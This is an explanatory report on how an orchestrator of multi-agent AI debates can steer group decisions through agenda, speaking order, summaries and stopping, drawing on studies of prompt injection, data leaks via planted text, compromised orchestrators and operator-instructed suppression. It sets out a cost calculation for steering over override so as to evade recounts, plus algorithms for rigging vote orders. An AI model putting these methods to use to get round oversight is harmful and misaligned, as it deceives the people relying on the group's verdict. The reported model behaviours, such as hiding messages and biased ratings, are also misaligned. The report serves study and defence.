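# How an orchestrator can steer a group of AI agents through agenda, turn order, summaries and stopping time

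## What an orchestrator decides besides the answer

An AI agent is a language model that has a role, a task and often tools such as web search or a command line, and that acts or answers in several steps. Developers now run many agents in groups. Such a group needs an orchestrator, a program or model that assigns tasks, routes messages and decides when the work ends. The orchestrator can be a few lines of code that call each agent in a fixed rotation, or a language model that reads the conversation so far and picks the next step.

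Groups of agents can be large. Moonshot, a Chinese company, reports that up to 300 agents can work through as many as 4,000 coordinated steps with its model Kimi K2.6, according to figures cited in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026). Many such systems split a job into parts and give each agent a different one. In multi-agent debate, several agents instead answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the system then combines the final answers into one. Researchers took up debate in the hope that agents reasoning along different lines would catch one another's mistakes. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) found 14 papers on debate from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although they last searched in July 2025. The idea has also reached ordinary products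 such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, for which the company recommends debugging with teams of agents that test different theories.

In a debate, the agents supply the answers and the votes. The orchestrator decides most other things, including what the group votes on, when each agent speaks and what each agent hears about the others. If an attacker controls the orchestrator, or if the orchestrator pursues an aim its owners never intended, could it use these decisions to control the outcome while every agent still chooses its own answers and votes?

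### One run, from question to decision

In a hypothetical case, an online shop's payment server begins to fail an hour after a software update. The company gives nine agents access to the logs and asks them to choose one of three responses. They can roll back to the previous version and lose any improvements the update made, patch the new version and release the correction at once, or wait and leave the server alone while they collect more evidence. Each agent has a speciality, such as the database, security or customer complaints, so each has its own view of which response is best. An orchestrator runs the discussion, and the company acts on the result.

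In *MADBench*, a benchmark for the security of debate systems, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a run like this with four components: an orchestrator O, agents A₁ to Aₙ, a number of debate rounds R, and a workspace W that holds the files, emails, web pages and tools the agents share. In their view, every debate system has an orchestrator, even if its designers don't describe one.

The run begins when the orchestrator receives the task q and applies a dispatch rule, which produces a set of instructions σ for each agent:

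(σ₁, …, σₙ) = Disp(q)

Here q is the question of what to do about the server, and σ₄ might tell the fourth agent to concentrate on the database logs. Each agent then proposes a first response, made up of an answer, the reasoning behind it and the evidence it relied on:

ρᵢ⁽⁰⁾ = Aᵢ(q, σᵢ, W)

The debate follows. In each round r, from 1 to R, every agent reads the previous responses of all the others and revises its own:

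ρᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ = Aᵢ(q, σᵢ, {ρⱼ⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾ for all j ≠ i}, W)

With nine agents and two rounds, each agent reads eight responses per round, and the run yields 27 responses in all. Finally the orchestrator applies an aggregation rule to the last set of responses and obtains the decision y:

y = Agg(q, ρ₁⁽ᴿ⁾, …, ρₙ⁽ᴿ⁾)

The aggregation rule can be a vote count. Liu and colleagues point out that it is often another call to a language model, which may have access to the workspace and so be able to act on the decision as well as announce it.

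In these formulas, Aᵢ is an agent's way of responding to what it reads. The orchestrator influences everything inside the brackets, because it gives out the instructions and the workspace and carries the messages. An orchestrator that cannot alter the agents themselves can therefore still alter their answers. The formulas assume that all agents speak at once and that the number of rounds is fixed. Many working systems let agents speak in turn or let the discussion end early, and someone then has to choose the speaking order or when to stop.

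### The orchestrator's powers

| Power | What the orchestrator sets | In the server case |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | The options and questions put to the group, and the order in which it decides them | Whether the first vote is between rolling back and patching, or on whether to act at all |
| Turn order | Who speaks when, and so what each agent has read before it speaks | Whether the database agent opens the discussion or closes it |
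| Relaying and summarising | What each agent learns of the others' answers | Eight full arguments, or one paragraph about them |
| Stopping | When discussion or voting ends | After the first round, or after the fifth |
| Aggregation | How the final answers become one decision | A majority vote, or the verdict of a judge |

Zhang divides an orchestrator's work slightly differently, into five decisions: when to create an agent, which agent to give a task, how the agents communicate, how to aggregate their outputs, and when to stop. The first decision amounts to choosing who votes. In the server case, the company already made that choice when it appointed the nine.

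How much an orchestrator can steer the group depends on the system's design. Motger and colleagues classified 151 designs from 141 research papers. Agents speak one after another in 42.4% of the designs, speak simultaneously in 47.0%, and alternate between the two in 8.0%. When agents speak simultaneously, no agent goes first, but something must still set the order in which the finished answers appear in the text that each agent reads. When agents take turns, an early speaker can anchor the later ones. In one version of ChatEval, a system that uses debate to judge the quality of texts, agents named Alice, Bob and Carol always speak in that order. Other designers shuffle the order or let a coordinator pick the next speaker. Motger and colleagues found that researchers rarely treat the order as a variable to control, so the published accuracy of a turn-taking system may partly reflect an order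 that nobody examined.

Most designs (86.1%) pass messages on word for word, while 10.6% summarise them, mainly to reduce cost and keep the text short enough for the model to read. An orchestrator that passes messages on word for word has less room to slant what the agents read, but it may still decide whose messages to pass on. In the SMoA system, for example, the lead agent chooses which contributions go to the next stage.

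One designated agent makes the final decision in 39.1% of the designs. In 52.3%, the group decides collectively, most often by majority vote. In another 4.0%, the group first tries to decide collectively, and a judge steps in if the agents tie or fail to agree. The designated agent usually reads the whole debate, but in some designs it sees only a summary that another agent wrote. It need not be the component that runs the discussion, although Motger and colleagues list systems in which a single agent leads, summarises and judges. The percentages cover research designs published up to mid-2025, so they don't show how often companies use each arrangement.

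### Where the powers sit in current software

Developers usually take an orchestrator from a framework rather than write one from scratch, and the framework's documentation shows fairly precisely which decisions the orchestrator makes.

Group chat is one of several patterns in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building systems of agents. The orchestrator picks the next speaker by rotation, by asking a model, or by any rule the developer writes. After each turn it sends the reply to all the other agents, so they all have the full history. The chat ends when it meets a termination condition. One of Microsoft's samples stops after four messages from agents. Another stops when the latest message comes from an agent named Reviewer and contains the letters "approve", so "I cannot approve this" would also end the chat. The older AutoGen library, on which Liu and colleagues built MADBench,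 works in much the same way. According to Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, a model in AutoGen chooses the speaker by reading the conversation and a short description of each agent, and the developer can replace that model with a function.

In group chat, the orchestrator has little control over what agents hear but a good deal over turns and endings. In a second Microsoft pattern, Magentic, a manager agent draws up a plan and then fills in a form after every round. According to Microsoft, the form covers whether the team has met the request, whether it is going in circles, whether it is making progress, who speaks next and what instruction that agent receives. At the end, the manager writes the final answer itself. One model thus controls the agenda, the turn order, the stopping decision and the aggregation. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) says, "Everything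 between the goal and the answer is the manager's call," though the developer chooses the participants and can cap the number of rounds, stalls and restarts.

Two default settings in Magentic affect who could notice a bad decision by the manager. A person can review the manager's plan before work starts, but this review is on by default in the .NET version and off in the Python version. The Python version also returns only the manager's final answer unless the developer asks for the agents' own contributions.

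An orchestrator has the most control over what agents learn from one another when they can't communicate directly. LangChain's *Subagents* describes a main agent that calls other agents as tools, deciding which to call, what to tell each one and how to combine their results. The subagents remember nothing between calls and report to the main agent instead of the user. One subagent can learn what another concluded only if the main agent passes it on, and the main agent normally sees only each subagent's last message. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which the main agent can create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents. OpenAI warns that the live stream of events is not a full transcript, but an investigator could later read each subagent's history in the saved records.

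LangChain and OpenAI intend these patterns mostly for dividing up work, and neither pattern includes a voting rule. A developer can build a debate among nine agents from the same parts, and the coordinating agent keeps its controls.

### Override and steering

An orchestrator can control the outcome crudely through override, which means ignoring the agents and issuing its own answer or action. For example, the nine agents might vote to roll back the server, and the orchestrator could announce that they chose to patch it. In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues add malicious instructions to the orchestrator's prompt. In the variant that targets accuracy, the orchestrator overrides the agents by disregarding their final responses and returning a wrong answer that the attacker specified.

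Steering is subtler because the orchestrator changes the outcome only by choosing the procedure, and the system still counts the agents' real answers or votes. In the server case, the orchestrator might choose which two options the agents vote on first, or close the discussion while opinion happens to favour the patch.

An orchestrator that cannot write the answer can still influence the procedure. The system in *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) separates these two powers cleanly. Its orchestrator never attempts the problem. It can request a new solution using an approach it names, have a worker compare several existing solutions and write a better one, or submit a solution as final, which sends it to a verifier. Workers therefore write every answer, but the orchestrator chooses which approaches they try, which solutions they compare and which one goes forward. Meng and Zhang designed the system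 to raise accuracy, and it takes no vote, so it is not an example of steering.

Meng and Zhang also compared two aggregation rules for choosing among several answers drawn from one model, using 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. One rule was a majority vote. The other was a judge, a further call to the same model, which read condensed versions of the reasoning and picked the best. Both rules chose from the same kind of samples. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the vote was right 65.3% of the time and the judge 74.7%. With Gemma 4 31B, the vote did better, at 44.7% against 37.3%, though each of those two figures had a spread of 5 points either way over three repeated runs. Changing only how an answer is picked can thus change the result, and which rule does better may depend on the model.

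A recount of the nine votes would expose an override, because it would contradict the announcement, but it would not expose steering. This check works only where there are votes to recount. If the orchestrator is also the designated judge, its verdict is the decision, so it hardly needs to steer. Steering is more useful to a misaligned orchestrator in designs where the agents decide collectively, which designers may have chosen so that no single component decides.

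A recount can't detect that an orchestrator steered the group through procedure, because the agents reasoned normally, the tally is correct, and the system followed its rule. The fault is that the same nine agents would have chosen differently under another order of votes or a later closing time, and those runs never happened. Choosing a procedure isn't suspicious in itself, since an honest orchestrator must also put some question first and stop at some point. The log of a single run can look identical whether the orchestrator picked the order at random or because it could predict the result.

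## How an orchestrator comes to serve another goal

An orchestrator built on a language model acts on the text it receives. Its developer writes its standing instructions, a user writes the request, and the agents send replies that may draw on web pages, emails and files from strangers. Anyone who can add to this text can try to change what the orchestrator does. Even without an intruder, the orchestrator may serve another goal because the operator, meaning the company that runs the system, has its own interest in the outcome, or because the model picked up aims in training that differ from its task.

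Some of these routes give an attacker much more control than others. An attacker who rewrites the standing instructions can give the orchestrator a goal that lasts for the whole run. With a hostile web page, an attacker more often tricks the orchestrator into a single bad action while it is still trying to do its job. To steer a vote, an orchestrator needs some idea of how the agents lean and a lasting reason to use that knowledge, so a momentary trick may not be enough.

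### Hostile content that arrives through an agent

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested what happens when an agent opens a hostile web page in AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks. The user makes an ordinary request to look at a page. The page contains a false error report, which makes running the attacker's file look like the next step of the job. The agent passes the error on as a status report, the system adapts its plan as it would to a real error, and an agent that can execute code runs the file. Security researchers call a component a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into misusing its own authority.

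With GPT-4o, the malicious code ran in 58% of trials under AutoGen's Magentic-One orchestrator, 62% under Crew AI, 65% under AutoGen's selector, 73% under its fixed rotation and 90% under MetaGPT. Each figure comes from 60 trials. Yet when a user directly asked GPT-4o systems to run such code, they never did, and they usually refused. Earlier attacks that plant instructions in a page almost never worked either. False status reports did work, probably because these systems have to act on error messages to be useful. In several Crew AI runs, a coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the agent to run it.

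Under fixed rotation, where the figure was 73%, no model chooses the next speaker, so the attack doesn't depend on persuading an orchestrator. The trials show how often hostile content redirected a whole system, but they don't show an orchestrator pursuing an attacker's goal through a discussion. They also used models from 2024.

In a second experiment, the orchestrator carries the attack from one agent to another. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, built a small company system with a data agent that queries a staff database and a notification agent that sends emails. The attacker can write only to the public part of the database, and plants text there. When an authorised employee asks a harmless question, the data agent reads the planted text, fetches private social security numbers and tells the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. The orchestrator passes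 this instruction to the notification agent. Neither agent has information about the other, so the theft depends on the orchestrator to connect them.

The researchers ran five models 3,000 times each and counted a run as a success only if the right data reached the right address. On average, GPT-4.1-mini leaked once every 4 to 9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once every 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once every 17 to 56. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked about once in 500 queries in one configuration and never in the others. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked in this set-up and often flagged the planted text as suspicious.

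Naik and colleagues then kept Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and gave it GPT-4.1-mini agents. This system leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker data agent had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator did not object to it. A strong orchestrator is therefore only a partial safeguard if weaker models filter what it reads.

### Requests and descriptions that shape the plan

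In many systems the orchestrator first turns the user's request into a plan, which sets out the subtasks, which agent does each one, and which subtasks use the results of others. A user can therefore influence the plan through the request itself, without hiding anything in a web page. In the server case, the employee who reports the fault could describe it in a way that leads the orchestrator to build the whole investigation around the patch.

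Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this route in *FlowSteer*. They call it workflow steering, meaning that the request steers the orchestrator, while this report uses "steer" for what the orchestrator does to the group. They first ran tasks without an attack, using GPT-4o-mini, and measured which subtask most influenced the final answer. They then added an argument for a false conclusion to the request and aimed it at either the most or the least influential subtask.

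With the plan frozen, the final answer matched the false conclusion in 27.78% of cases when the argument targeted the most influential subtask and 16.67% when it targeted the least influential. When the researchers reworded the arguments to sound authoritative and press for compliance, the rates rose to 57.41% and 53.70%. They then let the orchestrator draw up a new plan from the altered request, as it would in practice. The reworded arguments succeeded in 57.41% of cases for the most influential subtask and 60.18% for the least. Targeting the most influential subtask no longer helped, and most of the arguments' success came from their wording.

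The full attack also describes how the parts of the task should depend on one another, to keep the false argument on a favourable path through the new plan. Li and colleagues report that the full attack raises success by up to 55% over a plain malicious request. The attacker needs only the ordinary input box during the attack, although the researchers prepared it by studying the system's internal records. The attack still worked when they had to infer the plan's structure from the planner's outputs.

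The plan also depends on the information the orchestrator has about its agents. In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a planner reads a short description of each agent and assigns work accordingly. A supplier who registers an agent under a false description can change which agent gets which task, even though the orchestrator is still aiming to pick the best candidate.

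Labels have this effect on recent models too. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 1,890 tasks on 16 systems, with orchestrators that included GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. In each task, one of four subagents had a risky goal and the other three served the user. The researchers could change the labels showing which model a subagent was, or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family, without changing the model itself. Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response. When another subagent contradicted that response, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average. With the same software, the rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 100% for Kimi-K2.6.

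The 72.0% describes an unusual situation, however. Out of 27,826 valid runs, Mao and colleagues count 760 in which a risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. A language model scored the runs, and its scores agreed well but not perfectly with those of human experts on a sample of 96. Even so, the experiment shows that an orchestrator can favour one agent's view for reasons unrelated to the evidence. An orchestrator that also decides who speaks and whose arguments go forward could slant a discussion even if its only goal is the user's.

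### Altered instructions and MADBench

An attacker gains the most control by rewriting the orchestrator's standing instructions. This requires access to the configuration, which an employee or a software supplier may have. Liu and colleagues made this kind of rewriting one of six attack families in MADBench.

Each debate has five agents and one round of revision, and the orchestrator makes the final decision. All components run on GPT-4o unless stated otherwise. The 356 tasks, which yield 3,958 test cases, are 200 questions with known answers, 56 jobs involving email, travel or banking, and 100 harmful requests that the system should refuse. Each attacked run is paired with a clean run that uses the same task, model and random seed. An attack on accuracy counts as a success only if the clean run gave the right answer.

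The first four families of attack are adapted from attacks on single agents. In these, the attacker places malicious text in the request, in a file or email, or in a tool's description, or adds fabricated documents to the collection an agent searches. In the fifth family the attacker corrupts several agents, and in the sixth the attacker corrupts the orchestrator.

Debate weakened some attacks and strengthened others. Fabricated documents meant to change the answer succeeded only 74% as often against a debate as against a single agent, but malicious text in files and emails had a larger effect on the debate than on a single agent in 11 of 12 comparisons. In one banking task, the user asked only for a change of address, and planted text directed the agents to an unrelated bill. A single agent opened the bill but changed only the address. In the debate, two of the five agents at first recommended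 paying the bill. After one round, all five recommended paying it, and the orchestrator sent the money.

The corrupted agents and the corrupted orchestrator faced 100 factual questions:

| Attack | Model | Correct answers turned wrong | Runs with an unauthorised read or write |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colluding agent of five | GPT-4o | 14.81% | 58% |
| Two colluding agents | GPT-4o | 16.98% | 60% |
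| Three colluding agents | GPT-4o | 28.30% | 49% |
| Three malicious agents without a shared answer | GPT-4o | 11.32% | 52% |
| Three agents that tell each listener something different | GPT-4o | 5.66% | 74% |
| Three colluding agents | GPT-5 | 6.90% | 12% |
| Three colluding agents | GPT-6 Astra | 3.28% | 7% |
| Compromised orchestrator | GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |

The last column includes some harmless behaviour, because any write counts as unauthorised in the question tasks and the GPT-4o orchestrator sometimes saved its analysis to a file without being asked. The accuracy figures are based on fairly few questions. With 100 questions in total, 28.30% must be 15 of the 53 that the clean run answered correctly, and 3.28% must be 2 of 61.

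Three colluding agents in a group of five usually failed to change the answer, even though they were a majority. Honest agents seldom abandoned a correct answer, but the colluding agents would still have won a majority vote. The main protection was the orchestrator, which weighed evidence instead of counting votes. In one run with fabricated documents, three agents named John Clarke as the American physicist who won a share of the 2022 Nobel Prize, while two named John Clauser, who did win it. The orchestrator found no reliable source for Clarke and returned Clauser.

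The orchestrator's freedom to disregard the agents also explains the 100% in the bottom row. The compromised orchestrator issued the attacker's answer directly, so it didn't need to persuade an agent, choose a speaking order or arrange a vote. The figure measures the effect of overriding the agents and doesn't show how far steering alone would go. Liu and colleagues describe the attack as a baseline for direct control.

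The orchestrator causes an unauthorised write by calling the tool itself. It causes an unauthorised read by adding an instruction to the task it sends out, which the agents follow by opening the forbidden file. This second method works through the agents' behaviour, but it gives them a direct order instead of choosing a procedure and leaving the answer to them. The benchmark shows that GPT-4o follows malicious instructions placed in the orchestrator's prompt. A newer model might refuse some of them, but the comparison across models covers only colluding agents, so it does not test this.

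A test of steering would have to prevent the orchestrator from giving the final answer itself. A separate program would count the agents' actual votes, and the compromised orchestrator could control only things like the order of the options, the summaries or the stopping time.

### When an orchestrator would steer instead of override

Override is simpler than steering, and in a system like MADBench's it always works. An orchestrator would steer only if override were impossible or risky. A small calculation shows how risky override must be for steering to be the better choice.

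Suppose the orchestrator in the server case gains *v* if the company patches the server, and loses *c* if someone catches it interfering. A reviewer detects an override with probability *d* and then reverses it. Steering produces the patch with probability *s* and, for simplicity, nobody detects it. Override is then worth (1 − *d*)*v* − *dc* on average, and steering is worth *sv*. Steering is the better choice when

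*s* > 1 − *d*(1 + *c*/*v*)

If nobody checks, *d* is 0 and steering would have to work more than 100% of the time to beat overriding, so overriding is better. If a reviewer catches 30% of overrides and the penalty equals the prize, steering is better once it works more than 40% of the time. If a reviewer catches every override, steering is better even if it has only a slim chance of working. Steering must also improve on doing nothing, since the agents might choose the patch anyway. If all nine agents firmly favour rolling back, no order of votes will produce a patch, so *s* depends on how divided they are.

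Several ordinary safeguards raise *d* or rule out override. The company might have a separate program collect and count the nine votes, or have staff compare the decision with the transcript. It might also require consent. For instance, if it gives only the database agent the credentials to change the server and tells that agent to act only on a majority it can verify, the orchestrator needs real votes for the patch.

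These safeguards are still worth adding, because they stop the attack that succeeded every time in MADBench. But they still let the orchestrator choose the procedure, so if a company adds nothing else, a determined orchestrator may respond by switching from override to steering.

The calculation assumes that the orchestrator, or a person behind it, cares about the result and expects scrutiny. An attacker who wants to run code or steal data can often do so through a single tool call, as in the experiments on web pages and databases. Steering suits someone who wants the group's approval as well as the outcome, such as an operator who will later say that an independent panel of nine agents approved it.

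### Operators and models with an interest

An operator writes the orchestrator's instructions, so it can give the orchestrator another goal without breaking into anything. A firm that sells the shop its payment software might also run the incident service, and it might prefer patches to rollbacks because rollbacks make its updates look bad. It could state that preference in the orchestrator's instructions, or program a fixed speaking order that tends to favour patches. In the second case, the orchestrator is ordinary code, and no model needs to have a bad motive.

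*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tests how models respond to an operator's interest when they control what someone else sees. A model sorts 20 emails for a product manager. Its instructions add that the company has attracted attention over some topic, such as billing complaints. The wording ranges from a ban on treating the topic differently to permission to hide important messages about it. Suppression is the rate at which the model keeps important messages on that topic from the manager, minus the rate for other important messages.

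With permission, Llama 3.3 70B reached a suppression rate of 0.72 and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 fell in between. GPT-5.5 stayed near zero, and Claude Opus 4.7 was at zero under nearly every condition. Llama still reached 0.198 when its instructions forbade it to let the topic affect its decisions. An orchestrator that selects which messages to relay has similar power over its agents, so the choice of model could matter a great deal. However, the emails went to a person, and no group made a decision based on the ones that remained.

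The same researchers also gave a model a stake in a group decision. Five agents assess four candidates for a job, a grant or a similar award. One agent learns privately that it is affiliated with one of the candidates, and it doesn't have to disclose this. The others are neutral and run on cheaper models. All five privately rate the candidates from 0 to 20 on each criterion, discuss them for two rounds and rate them again. Six models took turns as the affiliated agent, across 12 sets of candidates and a total of 1,080 runs.

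The main measure was bias, meaning how much higher the interested agent rated its own candidate than similar candidates in its first private rating. When the instructions permitted manipulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias averaged 19.7 out of a possible 20 points. It gave its own candidate full marks and comparable rivals zero on every criterion. When the instructions prohibited manipulation, all six models' bias stayed below the 5% limit that the researchers had set in advance. The quality of the candidates made more difference overall than the wording or the incentive.

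This is some evidence that a model with an undisclosed interest will act on it when its instructions allow. It is weaker evidence about steering, because the interested agent is a member of the committee and can't choose the agenda or the closing time. The main measure also comes before the discussion, so it doesn't show whether the committee chose a different candidate. The researchers tried to score the discussion too, but dropped this measure because their automatic scoring agreed with human judgement only 76.9% of the time, below their 85% threshold. The interest also came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that models develop such interests themselves.

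A model's behavior on the committee also may not predict its behavior as an orchestrator. Across the first five of the study's six environments, the models' rankings for manipulation were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.055. For example, the model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when selling a product. Zaman and colleagues conclude that manipulation depends more on the task than on a fixed trait of the model, which suggests that developers would have to test models in the orchestrator role.

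*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested a model as an orchestrator hidden from the other agents. Groups of five agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked under a visible leader, under a hidden orchestrator, or as equals. The hidden orchestrator edited and redistributed messages at set turns, and the workers received them as updates to team policy. Half the conditions added long ethical instructions. In 180 of the 365 runs, the group faced a coercive shared-living scenario, and in the other 185 it reviewed a software specification.

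A keyword search of the workers' messages found no sign that any of them had noticed the orchestrator. In the shared-living scenario, Fukui compared groups on an index that rises with private monologue and protective language and falls with sexual content. Under the ethical instructions, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher than groups with a visible leader. Private monologue made up 43.7% of the orchestrator's actions, against 11.2% of its workers' actions. Fukui interprets this as dissociation, a withdrawal from the group that normal tests of output would miss.

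A simpler explanation for much of the monologue is that the hidden orchestrator had little reason to speak publicly, since, according to its instructions, members could not directly see its statements. Fukui acknowledges that the index relies on keywords without systematic human validation, and that the comparison between orchestrators and workers was not in the registered plan.

Hiding the orchestrator made no visible difference to the software review, but the task was too easy to reveal one because every group found at least one of the three planted errors. The keyword scoring also registered hits in all 60 runs on specifications without planted errors. The study suggests that agents can overlook an orchestrator that edits their messages. Neither scenario gave the orchestrator a preferred outcome, so the study leaves open whether it could use those edits to change a decision.

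All of these experiments ran on benchmarks or in simulations, and none of the studies documents a deployed orchestrator that steered a vote. Triedman and colleagues, for instance, attacked no live services. A database leak or an unauthorised payment leaves a victim and a trace, so people have a reason to investigate. If an orchestrator steers a vote, the company may never learn that there was an incident to report, because the vote is still valid.

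## Ordering the votes on a fixed set of options

Suppose the nine agents have finished discussing the payment server and are about to vote. Three rank rolling back first, patching second and waiting third. Three rank patching first, waiting second and rolling back third. The last three rank waiting first, rolling back second and patching third. If each agent votes for its favourite, the result is a 3–3–3 tie.

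Comparing the options two at a time can fail to produce a winner. Suppose six of the nine agents prefer rolling back to patching, six prefer patching to waiting, and six prefer waiting to rolling back. None of these 6–3 votes is close, but together they form a cycle. Social choice theorists call this a majority cycle, and the Marquis de Condorcet described it in the eighteenth century. It can arise even though each agent's own ranking is consistent, because a different set of six agents makes up each majority.

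The orchestrator has to put some pair to the vote first. The loser drops out, and the winner meets the remaining option:

| First vote | Result | Second vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or wait | Patch, 6–3 | Patch or roll back | Roll back, 6–3 |
| Roll back or wait | Wait, 6–3 | Wait or patch | Patch, 6–3 |
| Roll back or patch | Roll back, 6–3 | Roll back or wait | Wait, 6–3 |

The option that enters last wins every time, so the orchestrator can get any of the three. If it wants the patch, it starts with a vote between rolling back and waiting, which looks like a reasonable first question. The table assumes sincere voting, meaning that at each step an agent votes for the option it prefers. Agents that think ahead might vote differently.

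### The amendment and successive procedures

This kind of pairwise elimination is called the amendment procedure, and the US Congress and the British, Finnish, Swedish and Swiss parliaments use it. The agenda lists the options in order, *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. The group takes a majority vote between *a*₁ and *a*₂, then between the winner and *a*₃, and so on through the list. The winner of the last vote is the decision.

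Many other European parliaments, including those of Germany, Denmark and Spain, use the successive procedure, in which the group considers one option at a time. As *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) defines it, the group accepts an option if more than half the voters prefer it to every option still to come, and voting then stops. Otherwise the group drops that option for good and moves to the next.

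The successive procedure also lets the orchestrator get any result from the nine agents above, though it has to plan differently. To get the patch, it calls the first vote on rolling back. Only three of the nine agents prefer rolling back to both alternatives, so the group rejects it, and patching then beats waiting 6–3. If the orchestrator starts with the patch, the group ends up waiting, and if it starts with waiting, the group rolls back.

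The two procedures differ more when the group has a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. Under the amendment procedure, this option always wins because, wherever it is on the agenda, it beats the first option it is put against and every option after that.

The successive procedure gives no such guarantee. Suppose four agents now rank the options roll back, patch, wait; four rank them wait, patch, roll back; and one ranks them patch, roll back, wait. Patching beats both rolling back and waiting 5–4, so it is the Condorcet winner, although only one agent ranks it first.

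| Option put up first | Agents who prefer it to both others | What happens next | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | 4 of 9, rejected | Patch beats wait, 5–4 | Patch |
| Wait | 4 of 9, rejected | Patch beats roll back, 5–4 | Patch |
| Patch | 1 of 9, rejected | Roll back beats wait, 5–4 | Roll back |

An orchestrator that wants a rollback therefore offers the compromise first, while eight agents still have a chance of getting their favourite. Bredereck and colleagues note that a Condorcet winner is sure to win only if it is in one of the last two places on the agenda. The successive procedure is also generally easier to control through the agenda than the amendment procedure. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, cites an older result that if some agenda makes an option win under the amendment procedure, some agenda also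 makes it win under the successive procedure.

Current debate systems mostly avoid stepwise votes. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes the choices in MALLM, a framework for running discussions among agents. In simple voting each agent has one vote, and in ranked voting each agent ranks all the final answers. Both methods put all the answers to a vote at once, so there is no order of votes to choose. MALLM also offers consensus rules, which require 50%, 66% or all of the agents to agree on an answer. If drafts come up one at a time and the first to reach the threshold wins, this works rather like the successive procedure, and whoever decides which draft comes first has a similar power. A system that normally votes on everything at once may also use pairwise votes to break a tie such as 3–3–3.

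### Finding an order that makes a chosen option win

An orchestrator can try every order of three options, but 20 options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, too many to try. Bredereck and colleagues found methods that run in polynomial time, so the work grows at most as a fixed power of the numbers of voters and options. The methods assume that voters are sincere and that the orchestrator knows how they rank the options.

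For the amendment procedure, with an odd number of voters so that no pair ties, the method has four steps:

1. Count the head-to-head vote for every pair of options.
2. Find the smallest set of options in which every member beats every option outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. An option outside this set can't win under any agenda, so if the target is outside, stop.
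3. Arrange the members in a circle so that each one beats the next. A theorem about such networks guarantees that this is possible whenever the set has more than one member.
4. Read the circle backwards, ending with the target. This is the agenda. Each new option beats the survivor before it, and the target enters last.

Options outside the set can go anywhere on the agenda, because they lose to every member. In the cyclic example, patching beats waiting, waiting beats rolling back, and rolling back beats patching. Listing these options in reverse, with patching last, gives the agenda roll back, wait, patch, which is the second row of the first table.

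For the successive procedure, the orchestrator builds the agenda from back to front. It puts the target last, then looks for an option that would fail to win majority support against everything already on the agenda. It places that option at the front and repeats the search. If every remaining option would win such a majority, no agenda can make the target win.

The example with the compromise shows both outcomes. Suppose the target is a rollback. Five agents prefer the patch to rolling back, so the patch can't go directly in front of the rollback. Only four prefer waiting to rolling back, so waiting can go there, and the agenda becomes wait, roll back. Only one agent prefers the patch to both of these, so the patch can go first, and the finished agenda is patch, wait, roll back. The group rejects the patch, then rejects waiting, and ends up with the rollback. If the target is waiting, the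 method stops at once because both other options beat it 5–4, and no order of votes will make this group wait.

With *n* voters and *m* options, the work grows at most in proportion to *nm*² for the successive procedure and *nm*² + *m*³ for the amendment procedure. For nine agents and 20 options, the second expression is 11,600, a trivial amount of computing.

Knowing the rankings is harder, but an orchestrator that relays a debate has usually read every agent's answer and reasons before the vote, and it can ask the agents to rank the options on an innocent pretext. Under the amendment procedure, it needs only the majority result for each pair. A wide margin also leaves room for error in judging the rankings. In the cyclic example, two agents would have to change their minds to reverse a 6–3 vote, whereas one could reverse any of the 5–4 votes in the other example.

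A better rule for turning an order into a decision wouldn't stop the agenda from determining the outcome in the group with the 3–3–3 split. If "roll back" is replaced with "patch", "patch" with "wait" and "wait" with "roll back" throughout the nine rankings, the result is the same nine rankings. So if a rule treats the options alike apart from their order and produces a rollback from one agenda, it must produce the patch when the same replacements are made in that agenda. Repeating the replacements produces waiting. To avoid this, the system would have to ignore the agenda and decide some other way, such as by lot.

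Horan and Sprumont designed a sequential rule to improve on the two standard procedures, which fail several basic fairness conditions. The rule first shortlists every option that doesn't lose to any option earlier on the agenda, then picks the last option on the shortlist. Yang (2023) studied this rule in *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule*. An orchestrator still needs only polynomial time to find an agenda that makes its preferred option win.

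### How often the order could change the result

An orchestrator can use the amendment procedure only if the group has no Condorcet winner. Bredereck and colleagues ran their methods on 135 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, choosing those with complete rankings and an odd number of voters. For each set they calculated what share of the other options an agenda could turn into the winner:

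| Procedure | Sets with 3 or 4 options | Sets with 5 or more options |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | 15.7% | 8.1% |
| Amendment | 0.0% | 3.5% |

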